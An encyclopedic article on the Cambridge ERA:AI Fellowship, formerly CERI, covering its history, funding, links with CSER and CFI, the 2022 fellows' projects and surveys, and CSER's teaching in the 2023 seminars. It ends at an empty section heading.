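# The Cambridge ERA fellowship (formerly CERI) and its ties to CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

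## What the fellowship is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship is a paid research programme in Cambridge, England, for people who want to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each fellow carries out a ten-week research project with advice from an outside expert, who acts as a mentor, and help from the staff of ERA, which runs the programme. The first fellows took part in the summer of 2021. Until 2023, fellows' projects dealt with existential risk as a whole, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, whether from AI, pandemics, nuclear war or extreme climate change. Since 2024, the main fellowship has dealt only with AI. ERA says it has supported more than 200 researchers from over 30 countries across all its programmes.

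The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), both research centres of the University of Cambridge, work on the same subjects as the fellowship. Both are older than the fellowship, and some of their researchers have advised fellows or spoken to them, so an outsider could easily mistake the fellowship for a university programme.

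### The two centres

Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, set up CSER in 2012 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the philosopher Huw Price. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. The centre studies biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The fellowship covered nearly the same subjects in its first three years.

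CFI grew out of CSER. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave the university £10 million for it, as CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* reports, and the centre opened in 2016 with a planned life of ten years. Unlike CSER, CFI studies only AI, but it takes a wider view of the subject than CSER does, covering the ethics and social effects of AI today as well as the distant future. Its staff come from fields as varied as machine learning, literary studies and design. It has branches at Imperial College London and at Berkeley, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

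The university launched its Institute for Technology and Humanity in November 2023 to house CSER, CFI and a third centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, according to the Institute's *About*. All three were still there in 2026, although CFI's original ten years were running out. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war and AI, has directed CSER since March 2025, according to the Institute's *Sonja Amadae*. CFI has an executive director, Rachel Adams, and an academic director, Stephen Cave, who also co-directs the Institute, according to the Institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

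### From CERI to ERA

The summer fellowship began outside both centres, as the flagship project of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which Nandini Shiralkar founded in April 2021 while studying engineering at Trinity College. CERI aimed to make existential risk better known and to get more people to research it. Other projects followed, including an introductory course on existential risk. Students ran the course by themselves, while the fellowship soon needed both students and full-time organisers.

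That difference in staffing partly explains why Shiralkar announced in December 2022 that the fellowship would leave CERI. A new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), would run it from 2023. CERI would continue as a University of Cambridge student group, with local events such as HackX.

The CERI Fellowship became the ERA Fellowship, but the organisation called CERI kept its name and its student members and lost the fellowship, its largest project. People often say that CERI itself was renamed ERA, and ERA has put it that way too. In the summer after the split, ERA (2023) introduced itself as "previously known as CERI", and its website today dates ERA's own founding to 2021. The distinction matters for the fellowship's ties to the university because CERI was the part with a formal place there, as a student group.

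Shiralkar gave several reasons for the new name. Groups with similar aims had similar names, including SERI at Stanford, CHERI in Switzerland and BERI in Berkeley, and the organisers were tired of explaining which one they were. She also thought a new name might help them reach people they had missed under the old one, and she liked "ERA" because it was short and had pleasant associations. In the comments under the announcement, a reader objected that "Cambridge" carried prestige, which people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) tend to underrate, and that losing it was worse than having a confusing acronym. Shiralkar replied that the loss was outweighed by the freedom to run a similar programme elsewhere, which a name without a city gave ERA. She added that the 2023 programme would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship.

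So far, the reader seems to have been right. The main fellowship has never left Cambridge, and its full name still includes "Cambridge". By March 2024, ERA had instead dropped the words "Existential Risk Alliance", describing itself as "formerly" that in the announcement that limited the fellowship to AI (ERA 2024).

### How a fellowship works

The next cohort runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, and applications have closed. Anyone aged 18 or over could apply, with or without research experience. Candidates first filled in a form of mostly short essay questions, which ERA estimates in *About the Fellowship* should take about two hours. ERA planned to invite roughly the top fifth of applicants to a first interview in late September. In early October, it planned to invite those it was most excited about to a shorter second interview and contact their referees. The selectors most want to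 see how candidates reason under uncertainty and whether they admit what they do not know.

An earlier version of the application form was deliberately long, and applicants disagreed about whether it was worth the time. One commenter on the 2022 announcement knew people who had spent more than five hours on applications to similar fellowships and then got no feedback. Another thought the time was well spent because writing a proposal forced applicants to make a vague idea clearer. ERA agreed with the second commenter and said that several applicants had learnt something about existential risk from filling in the form.

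According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the cohort will have about 30 to 35 fellows in three streams. The technical AI safety stream covers research on how AI systems behave and how to keep them under human control. The AI governance stream covers laws, institutions and AI companies' internal rules. The technical AI governance stream covers tools, such as audits or checks built into computer chips, that a regulator could use to verify what a developer is doing.

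ERA settles each fellow's project and mentor after offering them a place. Staff first talk with the fellow about their background, goals and possible directions, and help them narrow the project to something that fits into ten weeks. They then work out what expertise the fellow needs and look for a mentor who has it. Fellows may suggest names, but the research manager makes the final choice, and ERA doesn't promise anyone a particular mentor. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) describes a slightly different order for that year, when applicants outlined a project in their application and refined it before they arrived.

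Each fellow has regular one-to-one talks about their project with both a research manager and a mentor. The research manager is a member of ERA's staff who keeps the project on course, finds the mentor, and comments on the research when they know the subject. In 2023 each research manager also led one cause area, such as biosecurity or climate change, and played a large part in choosing its fellows. The mentor comes from outside ERA, from a university, government body, think tank or AI company, and advises on content. They speak with the fellow for an hour a week, give feedback, suggest literature, make introductions and, if the fellow wants to publish, advise on where and when. If a fellow were designing a test for deceptive behaviour in AI models, the research manager would focus on whether the experiments could be finished on time, and the mentor on whether the test measured deception.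 The division is less strict in practice, because many research managers are active researchers who have mentored ERA fellows or may do so later.

A CSER or CFI researcher who mentors one fellow spends about ten hours on calls over a programme of the present length. This can make a great difference to the fellow, but mentoring carries no formal say in who gets in or how ERA runs the programme.

Fellows spend the ten weeks working in a shared office in central Cambridge, and there are also talks, workshops and social events. In 2025 there were more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops in eight weeks. At the end, each fellow presents at a research symposium and hands in a written output, such as a policy brief, working paper, technical report or documented code. In 2023 fellows also had to submit an abstract at the end of the first week, explaining how their project would reduce risk, and give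 a presentation in the fifth. Publication is optional. Shiralkar told Trinity College, Cambridge in 2023 that it was not the main aim, and called the programme "a hub for building a community among peers". A few of the strongest fellows can stay on in funded positions of six months or more.

In 2023 ERA paid fellows a salary at the rate of £31,200 a year, or about £4,800 for eight weeks, and housed them for free. The 2027 fellows will get £10,000 for ten weeks, or £1,000 a week instead of £600. According to ERA's answers to applicants, they will have to find their own rooms and pay for them out of this, although in August 2026 ERA was still offering on its home page to cover lodging.

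### Who pays

The first known grant was $50,450 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the effective altruism movement. It went to the local group EA Cambridge so that ten people could take part in CERI's 2021 fellowship. In *May-August 2021*, the fund's managers (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) wrote that similar summer programmes at the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had impressed them, and that they saw such programmes as a good way for people to test whether research suited them. Buck Shlegeris, who assessed the grant, thought the summer had gone well. This was a funder's impression more than an evaluation, based on survey data and what he called "my rough sense of the fellows".

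From 2022 on, the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

| Year | Funder | Sum first published | Revised sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $50,450 | – | Pay for ten fellows |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $509,543 | – | CERI's summer programme |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | £815,760 | £661,720 | ERA's first fellowship |
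| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £809,000 | – | First fellowship limited to AI |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | £1,876,458 | – | Two AI fellowships and a conference |

The first grant from Open Philanthropy was about ten times what the EA Infrastructure Fund had paid the year before. The three grants to ERA from 2023 to 2025 total roughly £3.35 million, using the revised figure for 2023. The 2025 grant makes up more than half of that, partly because Open Philanthropy meant it to cover two rounds of the fellowship and a conference on technical AI governance. No grant for 2026 has come to light.

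Open Philanthropy first announced £815,760 for the 2023 grant, but the later version of the announcement has £661,720, about 19 per cent less, with a note that Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2025. It gives no reason, though unspent money is one possible explanation. The cut is easy to miss because the older figure still circulates. Records of the 2024 grant disagree about its dollar value. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024), a record kept by the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mostly gives away, lists £809,000 and $1,015,101. One version of Open Philanthropy's announcement lists the same £809,000 but only $832,814, about 18 per cent fewer dollars, which may mean that this grant was also cut. Totals from second-hand sources also need checking. EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*, an entry in the effective altruism forum's wiki, gives about $1.75 million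 from Open Philanthropy by December 2023, but the two grants in its footnote add up to about $1.52 million even before the 2023 grant was cut.

Open Philanthropy's stated purpose has hardly changed. In 2022 it wanted to enlarge the community of people "motivated to improve the long-term future", and since 2024 it has listed the grants under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. The grants were meant to produce future researchers more than research, which fits what Shiralkar said about publication.

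When ERA took over the fellowship, it either had no legal entity of its own or did not rely on one. In 2023 it was a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism. The EA Forum's *Fiscal sponsorship* defines this as an arrangement in which an established non-profit lends a project its legal and tax-exempt status, usually for a fee. Rethink Priorities also did much of the operational work. Shiralkar said this freed her team to hold 34 events and give every fellow weekly support, but this was in a testimonial that Rethink Priorities used to attract further projects.

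It is unclear whether Rethink Priorities still sponsors ERA. ERA now has 27 staff across several programmes, including newer ones on AI security and on AI and biology, and calls itself a "global talent and research organisation". It mentions no sponsor, registered charity or company where it describes its people and history. The grant announcements do not settle the question, because Open Philanthropy named ERA as the recipient even in 2023, when Rethink Priorities was certainly its sponsor.

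Neither CSER nor CFI appears in these records as a funder of the programme or has a stated role in ERA's management. When the fellowship turned to AI in 2024, ERA said it was working "in collaboration with" both centres, without mentioning money or control. In 2026 ERA names the University of Cambridge as one of many sources of mentors, alongside the UK AI Security Institute, the RAND Corporation, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. CSER's list of its own achievements includes the launch of CFI, a conference series and more than thirty workshops, but not the fellowship.

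## Summer 2022: CSER researchers as mentors

CSER published its own account of mentoring fellows in the summer of 2022, when CERI ran the programme for the second and last time. The fellowship lasted ten weeks, from 4 July to 9 September, and had 24 fellows. More than 60 per cent were undergraduates, according to ERA. Each fellow got £5,600, a room at Emmanuel College, meals and travel expenses.

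CERI's stated aim for the summer shifted slightly between spring and autumn. In its call for applications, CERI hoped that very successful projects would slightly reduce the chance of human extinction or permanent collapse, and called learning about the field "a secondary goal". After the closing symposium in September, CERI wrote that it cared more about training future researchers than about the direct effect of their summer work. By that standard, mentors contributed mostly through what their fellows did afterwards, which is harder to trace than a paper.

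### Getting in

About 650 people applied, or 27 for every place. The form included essay questions that the organisers expected to take about two hours. Two people, including the lead for the relevant cause area, marked each form without knowing whose it was. The best applicants then had a short interview. The selectors looked for motivation to reduce existential risk as well as research ability, so most of those who got in were probably already keen on the field.

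The critic who objected to the long form that December estimated how much time it had wasted. If the weakest fifth of applicants, 130 people, had each spent an hour on the form and learnt nothing from it, a 20-minute form would have saved them about 87 hours in total. The critic suggested a short first round to filter people out, and was also sorry that applicants who narrowly missed a place got no feedback. The form's main defender replied that individual feedback would take a member of staff a few hundred hours, and doubted that students would have put the saved time to much better use. The defender, who had apparently got in, admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

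The critic's figure is, if anything, too low. At two hours each, 650 applicants spent 1,300 hours on the form. Twenty-four fellows working 40-hour weeks would work about 9,600 hours over the whole summer, so applicants spent roughly one hour applying for every seven hours of fellowship. Whether that was too much depends on how many applicants benefited from writing the essays, and the organisers' only evidence was comments from "several applicants". The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran a similar programme, had a comparably long form, which it expected to take most people between one and four hours, according to SERI (2022).

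### Finding mentors

CERI chose its fellows before finding them mentors. It planned to tell successful applicants by late April, and the cause-area leads then worked on project ideas with them and found each a mentor before July. Researchers could register through CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*. CERI would then send them a list of fellows with similar interests, and they could say whom they wanted to advise. CERI offered mentors £40 an hour, or £400 for the summer at an hour a week, so few established researchers probably did it for the money.

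Shiralkar also spoke at CSER's conference that year about setting up CERI and how researchers could get involved in its projects, according to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2022*. It is unclear whether any mentors signed up because of the talk.

For the symposium on 5 September, CERI listed 19 projects by 21 fellows, with 25 named mentors and two anonymous ones. CSER said that "several" of its researchers and affiliates had mentored fellows, and its account mentions three of the mentors CERI named: Lalitha Sundaram, Cecil Abungu and Haydn Belfield. Between them, they advised four fellows on three projects.

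CSER's account is incomplete. Catherine Rhodes mentored Hamza Chaudhry, who studied how international health institutions should govern catastrophic biological risks. Rhodes works on the international governance of biotechnology and was CSER's executive director from 2019 to 2021 and later an affiliate, according to CSER's *Catherine Rhodes*. Counting Chaudhry, at least five of the 24 fellows had a mentor with ties to CSER. There may have been more, because CERI did not say where its mentors worked. Neither CERI nor CSER mentioned CFI in connection with that summer's mentoring.

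The four mentors with CSER ties advised about a fifth of the cohort. That is a large share for one small research centre, but most fellows got their advice elsewhere. These mentors advised two of the four projects on biological risk, one of the four on nuclear risk and one of the three on AI governance, but none of the three technical AI projects or the two on extreme climate change. They were easier to meet than most mentors, though. Three of them, Abungu, Rhodes and Sundaram, are the only mentors in the cohort's group photograph.

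### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney worked on how to stop someone from ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus. Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies, which speeds up work on vaccines and drugs. The same service could help someone rebuild smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. Companies can check orders before filling them, but this is getting harder because there are more suppliers, some laboratories can now make DNA on a benchtop machine, and short pieces of about 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) have become easier to join into longer ones.

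Pálya and Delaney asked whether companies had the technical means to meet the existing screening guidance. They reviewed the methods in use and in development and compared two approaches. In list-based screening, a company compares the order with a list of sequences from known dangerous organisms. This is fairly simple, but it can miss a sequence that someone has altered or designed from scratch. The other approach uses machine learning to predict what a sequence would do in an organism, whether or not it resembles anything on the list. This could catch new threats, but a company would have to rely on predictions that are hard to check.

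They wrote a policy briefing and, when CSER reported on the project, were preparing an academic review. It is unclear whether the review came out. CSER named only Sundaram as their mentor, but Becky Mackelprang of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American body, also mentored them. That April, Mackelprang had edited EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), which recommended updates to the US government's guidance on the same problem. Sundaram's expertise was closer to British policy. As a CSER research associate, Sundaram co-wrote *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security* with Hobson and colleagues for the British government. The two mentors complemented each other well, but CSER deserves only part of the credit for their advice.

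The subject was well chosen. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 screening had become central to biosecurity policy in the United States, the European Union, Britain and New Zealand, but that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers had publicly identifiable screening. Nothing connects these policies to the 2022 briefing, however. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, Delaney left biosecurity for AI and later worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He also commented on a draft of ERA's review of its 2023 events.

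### AI and state surveillance

Catherine Brewer, with Abungu as her mentor, tried to predict how AI would change state surveillance around the world over the next 15 years. She studied similar earlier technologies and past changes in how states watched their citizens, looking for patterns that might repeat. She then used the existing literature to weigh the harms and benefits, especially those related to existential risk. Surveillance might reduce that risk by catching someone preparing a biological attack, but it might also increase it by helping a dictatorship stay in power indefinitely.

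In the last part, Brewer questioned whether a state must always give up privacy to gain security. For instance, if a technical safeguard allowed the authorities to detect a threat without reading everyone's messages, some objections to surveillance would be much weaker. She examined how much such safeguards could achieve and what this meant for the ethics of surveillance. The project's historical cases can suggest what states might do with a new tool, but AI may make surveillance so much cheaper that the old limits no longer hold.

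Brewer presented the work at the symposium, and CSER mentions no written output. By CERI's own standard, her later career matters more than written output. ERA says she went on to work for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the programme's funder.

### Machine learning in nuclear command

Peter Rautenbach's project is the best documented. He studied how flaws in machine learning could make a state more likely to use nuclear weapons by mistake. He concentrated on early-warning systems, which detect incoming missiles, and on software that helps commanders make decisions. His mentor, Belfield, had worked at CSER since January 2017 and wrote mostly about AI and security, according to the Rothermere American Institute's *Haydn Belfield*.

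Rautenbach combined the literature on nuclear deterrence with that on AI safety, looking mainly at the United States and its allies. In his report, *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (2022), he accepts that machine learning could reduce false alarms, since it does not get tired and can sort through more data than a human analyst. But developers would have to train an early-warning system largely on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and can assign high confidence to wrong answers. An operator who could not see how the system had reached its conclusion would have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

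Rautenbach was at least as worried about the operators as about the machines. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought five were far too few for a real first strike and correctly reported a false alarm. Rautenbach argued that such human doubt had helped prevent nuclear war, and that people might lose the habit of doubting as they came to trust the machines.

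Experts at workshops held in 2020 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute were less worried about one possible use, software that forecasts an enemy attack before it begins. They doubted that a state would strike first on such a forecast alone, and expected it to wait for confirmation from early-warning systems. Rautenbach replied that waiting would defeat the purpose of having a forecast, and that leaders in a crisis might be less patient than the experts imagined. Neither side had much evidence, because nobody had data on how commanders would behave when using such a system. Rautenbach relied instead on past false alarms and on failures of machine learning elsewhere, such as in image recognition. He therefore recommended, among other things, that funders pay for experimental wargames.

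Rautenbach continued the project after the summer, publishing *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022) with the Arms Control Association in September and finishing the longer report in November with a further grant. According to the European Leadership Network's *Peter Rautenbach*, he later began a part-time doctorate at the University of Leicester, in which he uses wargames to study how AI advice affects human decisions in nuclear crises. Through this research, he is now collecting the evidence that his report lacked.

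This is the strongest evidence of CSER's influence in 2022. In the report, Rautenbach thanked Belfield for "non-stop support", which suggests more than an hour a week. He also thanked Matthew Gentzel and Christian Ruhl, who were mentoring other nuclear fellows that summer, and Kayla Matteucci, who had spoken on nuclear command at the CSER conference where Shiralkar presented CERI. Because some of these specialists were from outside CSER, it is impossible to isolate Belfield's influence on what Rautenbach did next.

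### What the fellows said

That summer the similar programmes at Stanford, in Switzerland and in Cambridge jointly surveyed their fellows, which made it possible to compare the three programmes.

| | Stanford (SERI) | Switzerland (CHERI) | Cambridge (CERI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 325 | about 80 | about 650 |
| Fellows | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Attendance | mostly remote | partly in person | almost all in person |

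The organisers gave out questionnaires at the start, middle and end. Of the 78 fellows, 68 filled in at least one and 50 completed the last. The answers were anonymous, so fellows made up a personal code and repeated it on each form to let the organisers match them. Because many skipped a form or got the code wrong, the organisers could match only 25 people's final answers with their first ones, or about eight per programme if evenly spread.

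At the start, fellows put their chance of spending at least five years in a job closely related to existential risk at about 0.8 on average, and this did not measurably rise. Since 0.8 leaves little room for improvement, the lack of a rise may reflect whom the programmes admitted more than what they did for them. Swiss fellows, chosen from a much smaller pool and partly for being new to the subject, started lower and changed their minds more, in both directions. An organiser of a similar fellowship in Chicago reported that participants, many of whom had never heard of existential risk, came to see it as much more important. CERI had fewer people to convince because it had picked 24 people out of 650 partly for their motivation.

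Fellows rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant as much as they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. That is a decent result, although some of them may never have done such an internship. Their confidence about taking on a large research project stayed about the same on average, as most gained a little and a few lost a lot. They may have learnt how hard research is, or learnt less than they thought, and self-reports cannot show which. The survey's analyst thought it would be interesting to ask the mentors whether their fellows had improved, which would have been a better test.

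Nearly everyone found their mentor pleasant, but ratings of mentors' usefulness seemed to have two peaks, possibly because some fellows got a lot from their mentors and others rather little. The wording of the scale may also explain this, since its bottom was labelled "not very useful" and a fellow who gave a low score may have meant something milder than "useless". Most Cambridge fellows credited themselves with more than half of their project idea, whereas almost no Stanford fellow did. This fits CERI's practice of choosing the fellow first and the mentor later. It also suggests that a typical Cambridge mentor, from CSER or elsewhere, helped more with improving a question than with choosing it.

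Fellows said their biggest gains were in networking, research skills and prospects for academic jobs. Those who attended at least partly in person left with about ten people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with four for remote fellows. Cambridge fellows also rated their enjoyment of the summer about one point out of ten higher than the others did, perhaps because they were all in one place. One Cambridge fellow reported losing 200 hours, half of the working time, to organisational problems and rated the gain in research skills at 1 out of 10, but still gave the summer a 7 for enjoyment.

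The person who analysed the answers had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but had not helped run the fellowship day to day. This connection calls for some caution, especially where the analyst sorted free-text answers into categories. But the analyst disclosed it and prominently reported the flat career and confidence figures, which someone promoting the fellowship might have played down. A bigger worry is that more than a third of the fellows did not complete the final questionnaire. If disappointed fellows were less likely to complete it, the averages are too high.

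The organisers did not ask who a fellow's mentor was or where the mentor worked, so the ratings cannot be used to compare CSER's mentors with the others. With only about five such fellows in Cambridge, asking would have made it easy to work out which fellow had given which answers.

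## Summer 2023: CSER researchers in the seminar programme

In 2023 CSER researchers mostly taught the fellows as a group, giving ten of the summer's 33 talks and workshops. That year's fellows were the first cohort after the fellowship left CERI and took the ERA name. According to ERA, the programme ran for eight weeks, from 3 July to 25 August, two weeks shorter than the year before.

### The fellows and the staff

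*Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) reports that ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one cause area. Trinity College's figure of more than 600 applicants is a count of applications. Nearly half of the applications were for AI governance or technical AI safety. ERA interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31.

ERA later wrote that it had brought 24 researchers together, probably because the other seven took part remotely. It had planned about 20 places, all in Cambridge, but received so many good applications that it also accepted people it could not host there. No published count of remote fellows confirms that there were seven. If there were, Trinity College, Cambridge was wrong to write that all 31 came to the city.

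ERA had asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the application form, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. ERA called the two-hour limit unrealistic and a mistake. Nine of the 17 thought the form slightly too long and eight thought it about right, though rejected applicants may have felt differently.

ERA decided not to ask applicants what they would do that summer if it rejected them, because they would have had a reason to make their alternatives sound worse. This was sensible, but it left ERA without an easy way to estimate its counterfactual impact, the difference the programme made compared with what fellows would have done without it.

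OscarD is Oscar Delaney, who studied DNA screening with Hanna Pálya as a fellow in 2022. CSER's Lalitha Sundaram was one of their two mentors. Delaney and Pálya returned as staff in 2023. Delaney was research manager for biosecurity, and Pálya was community manager and looked after the biosecurity fellows in Cambridge, according to Shiralkar's post *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (signed nandini, 2023). It is unknown whether Sundaram's advice influenced their return.

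### ERA's theory of change

That summer ERA published its theory of change, an explanation of how its programme was meant to reduce existential risk. ERA aimed to increase the number of people researching the subject. Fellows would learn about it, gain research skills, find out whether the work suited them and meet people they might work with later.

The fellowship centred on a research project. Seminars were meant to give fellows a wider view of the field than one project could, and to teach general skills such as writing and forecasting. ERA hoped that reading groups, social events and visits to other organisations would lead to collaborations and keep fellows in the field after August.

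ERA rated its confidence in each assumption behind the plan:

| Assumption | Confidence | ERA's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows want to learn | High | At least 81% made research skills or knowledge a top priority |
| Networking leads to collaboration | High | Earlier fellows valued networking most |
| Projects suit the fellows | Medium | ERA matches mentors to fellows, but mentors steer the research |
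| Established researchers will engage with fellows | Medium | ERA had found a variety of speakers |
| Fellows stay in existential risk research | Low | Personal contacts and "rough googling" |

The rating for networking looks too high. Fellows had said they valued meeting people, which does not show that they later worked together, although ERA also cited academic studies of networking in general. The lowest rating reflected a lack of data more than doubt. ERA guessed that about 80 per cent of earlier fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk and about 60 per cent were doing research.

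ERA deliberately left out one assumption, that more and better research reduces existential risk. It accepted that people could contest this and pointed readers to sceptical work. ERA would also count it as a success if a fellow either stayed in the field or found that something else suited them better, and it asked how anyone could then tell real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes".

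In the theory of change, the university is mainly a source of practical help. ERA credited its "cooperation with the University of Cambridge" and its close ties with EA Cambridge for arrangements such as the shared office and accommodation. It mentioned neither research centre in that connection, but named CSER among the organisations with which it planned networking events. An impact consultant who commented on the post ranked the theory in the top tenth of the more than 20 they had worked on or evaluated. But the consultant noted that it dealt almost entirely with benefits to fellows, and suggested working out what mentors and the university might gain, such as a supply of future researchers and students. The criticism was fair, because ERA was relying on CSER's staff for a good deal of unglamorous teaching.

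### Who taught what

The fellowship opened with a workshop on 4 and 5 July. Gideon Futerman, ERA's research manager for climate change, introduced the key concepts, and fellows watched a recorded workshop by Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities on writing a theory of change for a project. CSER researchers gave the other six sessions, so they were the only outsiders to teach live that week.

Sundaram spoke on governance. SJ Beard, a philosopher at CSER, gave one session on the history and ethics of the field and another on its methods. Lara Mani taught fellows how to do a literature review and, with Luke Kemp, introduced foresight, a set of structured ways to think through possible futures. CSER also offers its own material on these subjects, including a methodological toolkit and a map of the history of existential risk.

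Kemp's other session was called "Agents of Doom and Deep Systems Analysis". The title suggests that it focused on the people and institutions that create risks, and the systems they belong to, more than on any single hazard. Kemp discusses similar topics in a podcast interview, Global Player's *Existential Risks*, including how human biases and hierarchies of power contribute to catastrophic risk, and how a bad government response could leave a society weaker. A fellow designing an experiment on AI models would not have needed this material for the project, but might well not have come across it otherwise.

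After the first week, CSER's share fell to four of the remaining 25 events, and the talks became more specialised. Constantin Arnscheidt spoke on climate change and cascading risk, in which one failure sets off others. Aaron Tang and Futerman discussed solar radiation modification, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Paul Ingram described 40 years of trying to engage governments on nuclear risk.

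Matthijs Maas, who was at both CSER and the Legal Priorities Project, gave the fourth talk, on whether and how a society might hold back from building a technology such as advanced AI. He covered the ethics, history and strategy of such restraint. One fellow that summer was studying almost the same problem. According to ERA, the fellow used past campaigns, such as those against genetically modified organisms, to judge whether protesters could slow AI down. Maas spoke in the seventh of the programme's eight weeks, too late to change much in the fellow's project.

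ERA gives the number of speaker events as 34, and once as 35. Its list has 34 rows, but one is only a heading for a trip to Oxford, which leaves 33 events.

| Organisation | Events | When | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | 10 | Six in week 1, four in weeks 4 to 7 | Methods, history, governance, climate, nuclear risk, pausing AI |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 4 | Week 3, in Oxford | Technical AI safety, the institute's own work |
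| Rethink Priorities | 4 | Weeks 1 to 3 | Theories of change, AI governance, funding, writing |
| CFI | 0 | – | – |

CSER gave ten sessions, more than the other two organisations combined. Two of these also involved another organisation, but even without them CSER would have given twice as many as either of the others. CSER also taught fellows earlier in the programme, giving most of the opening overview of the field, which some fellows had never studied before. Fellows met the Oxford institute's researchers on one day trip, after they had settled their topics.

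Maas's talk was CSER's only contribution on AI. The technical speakers came from the Oxford institute and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood had assessed the fellowship's first grant in 2021. Sébastien Krier of DeepMind answered questions about governance. The absence of anyone from CFI on the list is surprising, because CFI was the Cambridge centre that specialised in AI, and AI was the most popular subject among applicants. Nothing indicates whether ERA invited anyone from CFI. The centre was in the same city and many of the events were online, so distance cannot have been the obstacle.

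### What the fellows thought

In ERA's survey at the end of the summer, fellows rated the knowledge they had gained at 8.4 out of 10 on average, the events at 7.7 and their gain in research skills at 7.1. Many particularly praised the introductory workshop and a weekly discussion group on existential risk with an outside facilitator. Fellows who were new to the field got the most from the workshop. Some with more experience found it less useful, though most of them still learnt something.

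This is good evidence that fellows liked CSER's teaching, but the 8.4 is a score for the whole summer, and ERA did not publish ratings for individual speakers. Most fellows answered the survey, though ERA acknowledged that unhappier fellows may have been less likely to respond. It also warned that people tend to remember the beginning and end of a programme best, which could have favoured a workshop held in the first week. The score for research skills can't be compared with the 5.7 from 2022, because the 2022 survey measured it relative to an academic internship.

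The most common complaint about the events was that ERA announced them late, often by just adding them to a calendar. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation. ERA thought the late planning had the advantage of giving speakers more flexibility.

Fellows also wanted more training in research methods, although CSER had given three sessions on them. But different projects needed different skills. A mathematical study of AI agents and a study of treaties against extreme risks share few methods, and a general introduction to foresight or literature reviews would help little with either. ERA admitted that it had tried to teach research skills "rather unsuccessfully". It also thought that the field of existential risk research offered little training of this kind to early-stage researchers.

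Fellows had little time to change their research topics after the workshop. They had refined their proposals before arriving, and their abstracts were due about two days after Beard, Kemp and the others finished. According to ERA, the sessions influenced some fellows' research questions, and others said they might have changed direction if they had not already chosen one.

ERA was more interested in the workshop's effect on how fellows argued with each other. It wanted them to feel free to disagree with speakers, staff and effective altruism, and told them in a message that there was "no 'Official ERA line'" on most issues. Some speakers belonged to the effective altruism movement, while others were ambivalent about it or critical of it. ERA had medium confidence that the opening sessions showed fellows that disagreement was welcome, and that these sessions and the discussion group kept fellows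 thinking about the field's big questions. It had high confidence that the reading groups got people talking across cause areas, but only weak confidence that the mix of events gave the areas equal standing.

These ratings seem about right, given that ERA had no comparison group. ERA conceded that many projects already dealt with the big questions. One fellow, for example, found that existential risk researchers think mostly about the hazard, while researchers on ordinary disasters pay more attention to who is vulnerable. A fellow with such a project would have discussed how to think about risk regardless of who gave the opening talks. Futerman and Shiralkar, who wrote the review, had also helped to run the programme they were judging.

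Networking went less well. ERA had meant the programme to move from teaching towards introductions to experts, but this "didn't really occur". In August many researchers were on holiday and fellows wanted to get on with their projects. Some fellows visited Conjecture, an AI company, and Trajan House in Oxford, but ERA's review does not mention the planned event with CSER. The talks still led to a few useful contacts. One speaker invited fellows to get in touch, and several calls followed that ERA thought unlikely to have happened otherwise. ERA did not name the speaker, so it is unclear whether they were from CSER. ERA judged that mentors, research managers and other fellows did more than the events to connect people with the field.

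CSER made at least one such connection after an earlier summer. Staff from CSER and ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, approached a 2022 nuclear fellow about a joint project. The fellow thought this would have been very unlikely to happen without the fellowship.

### Few CSER names among the mentors

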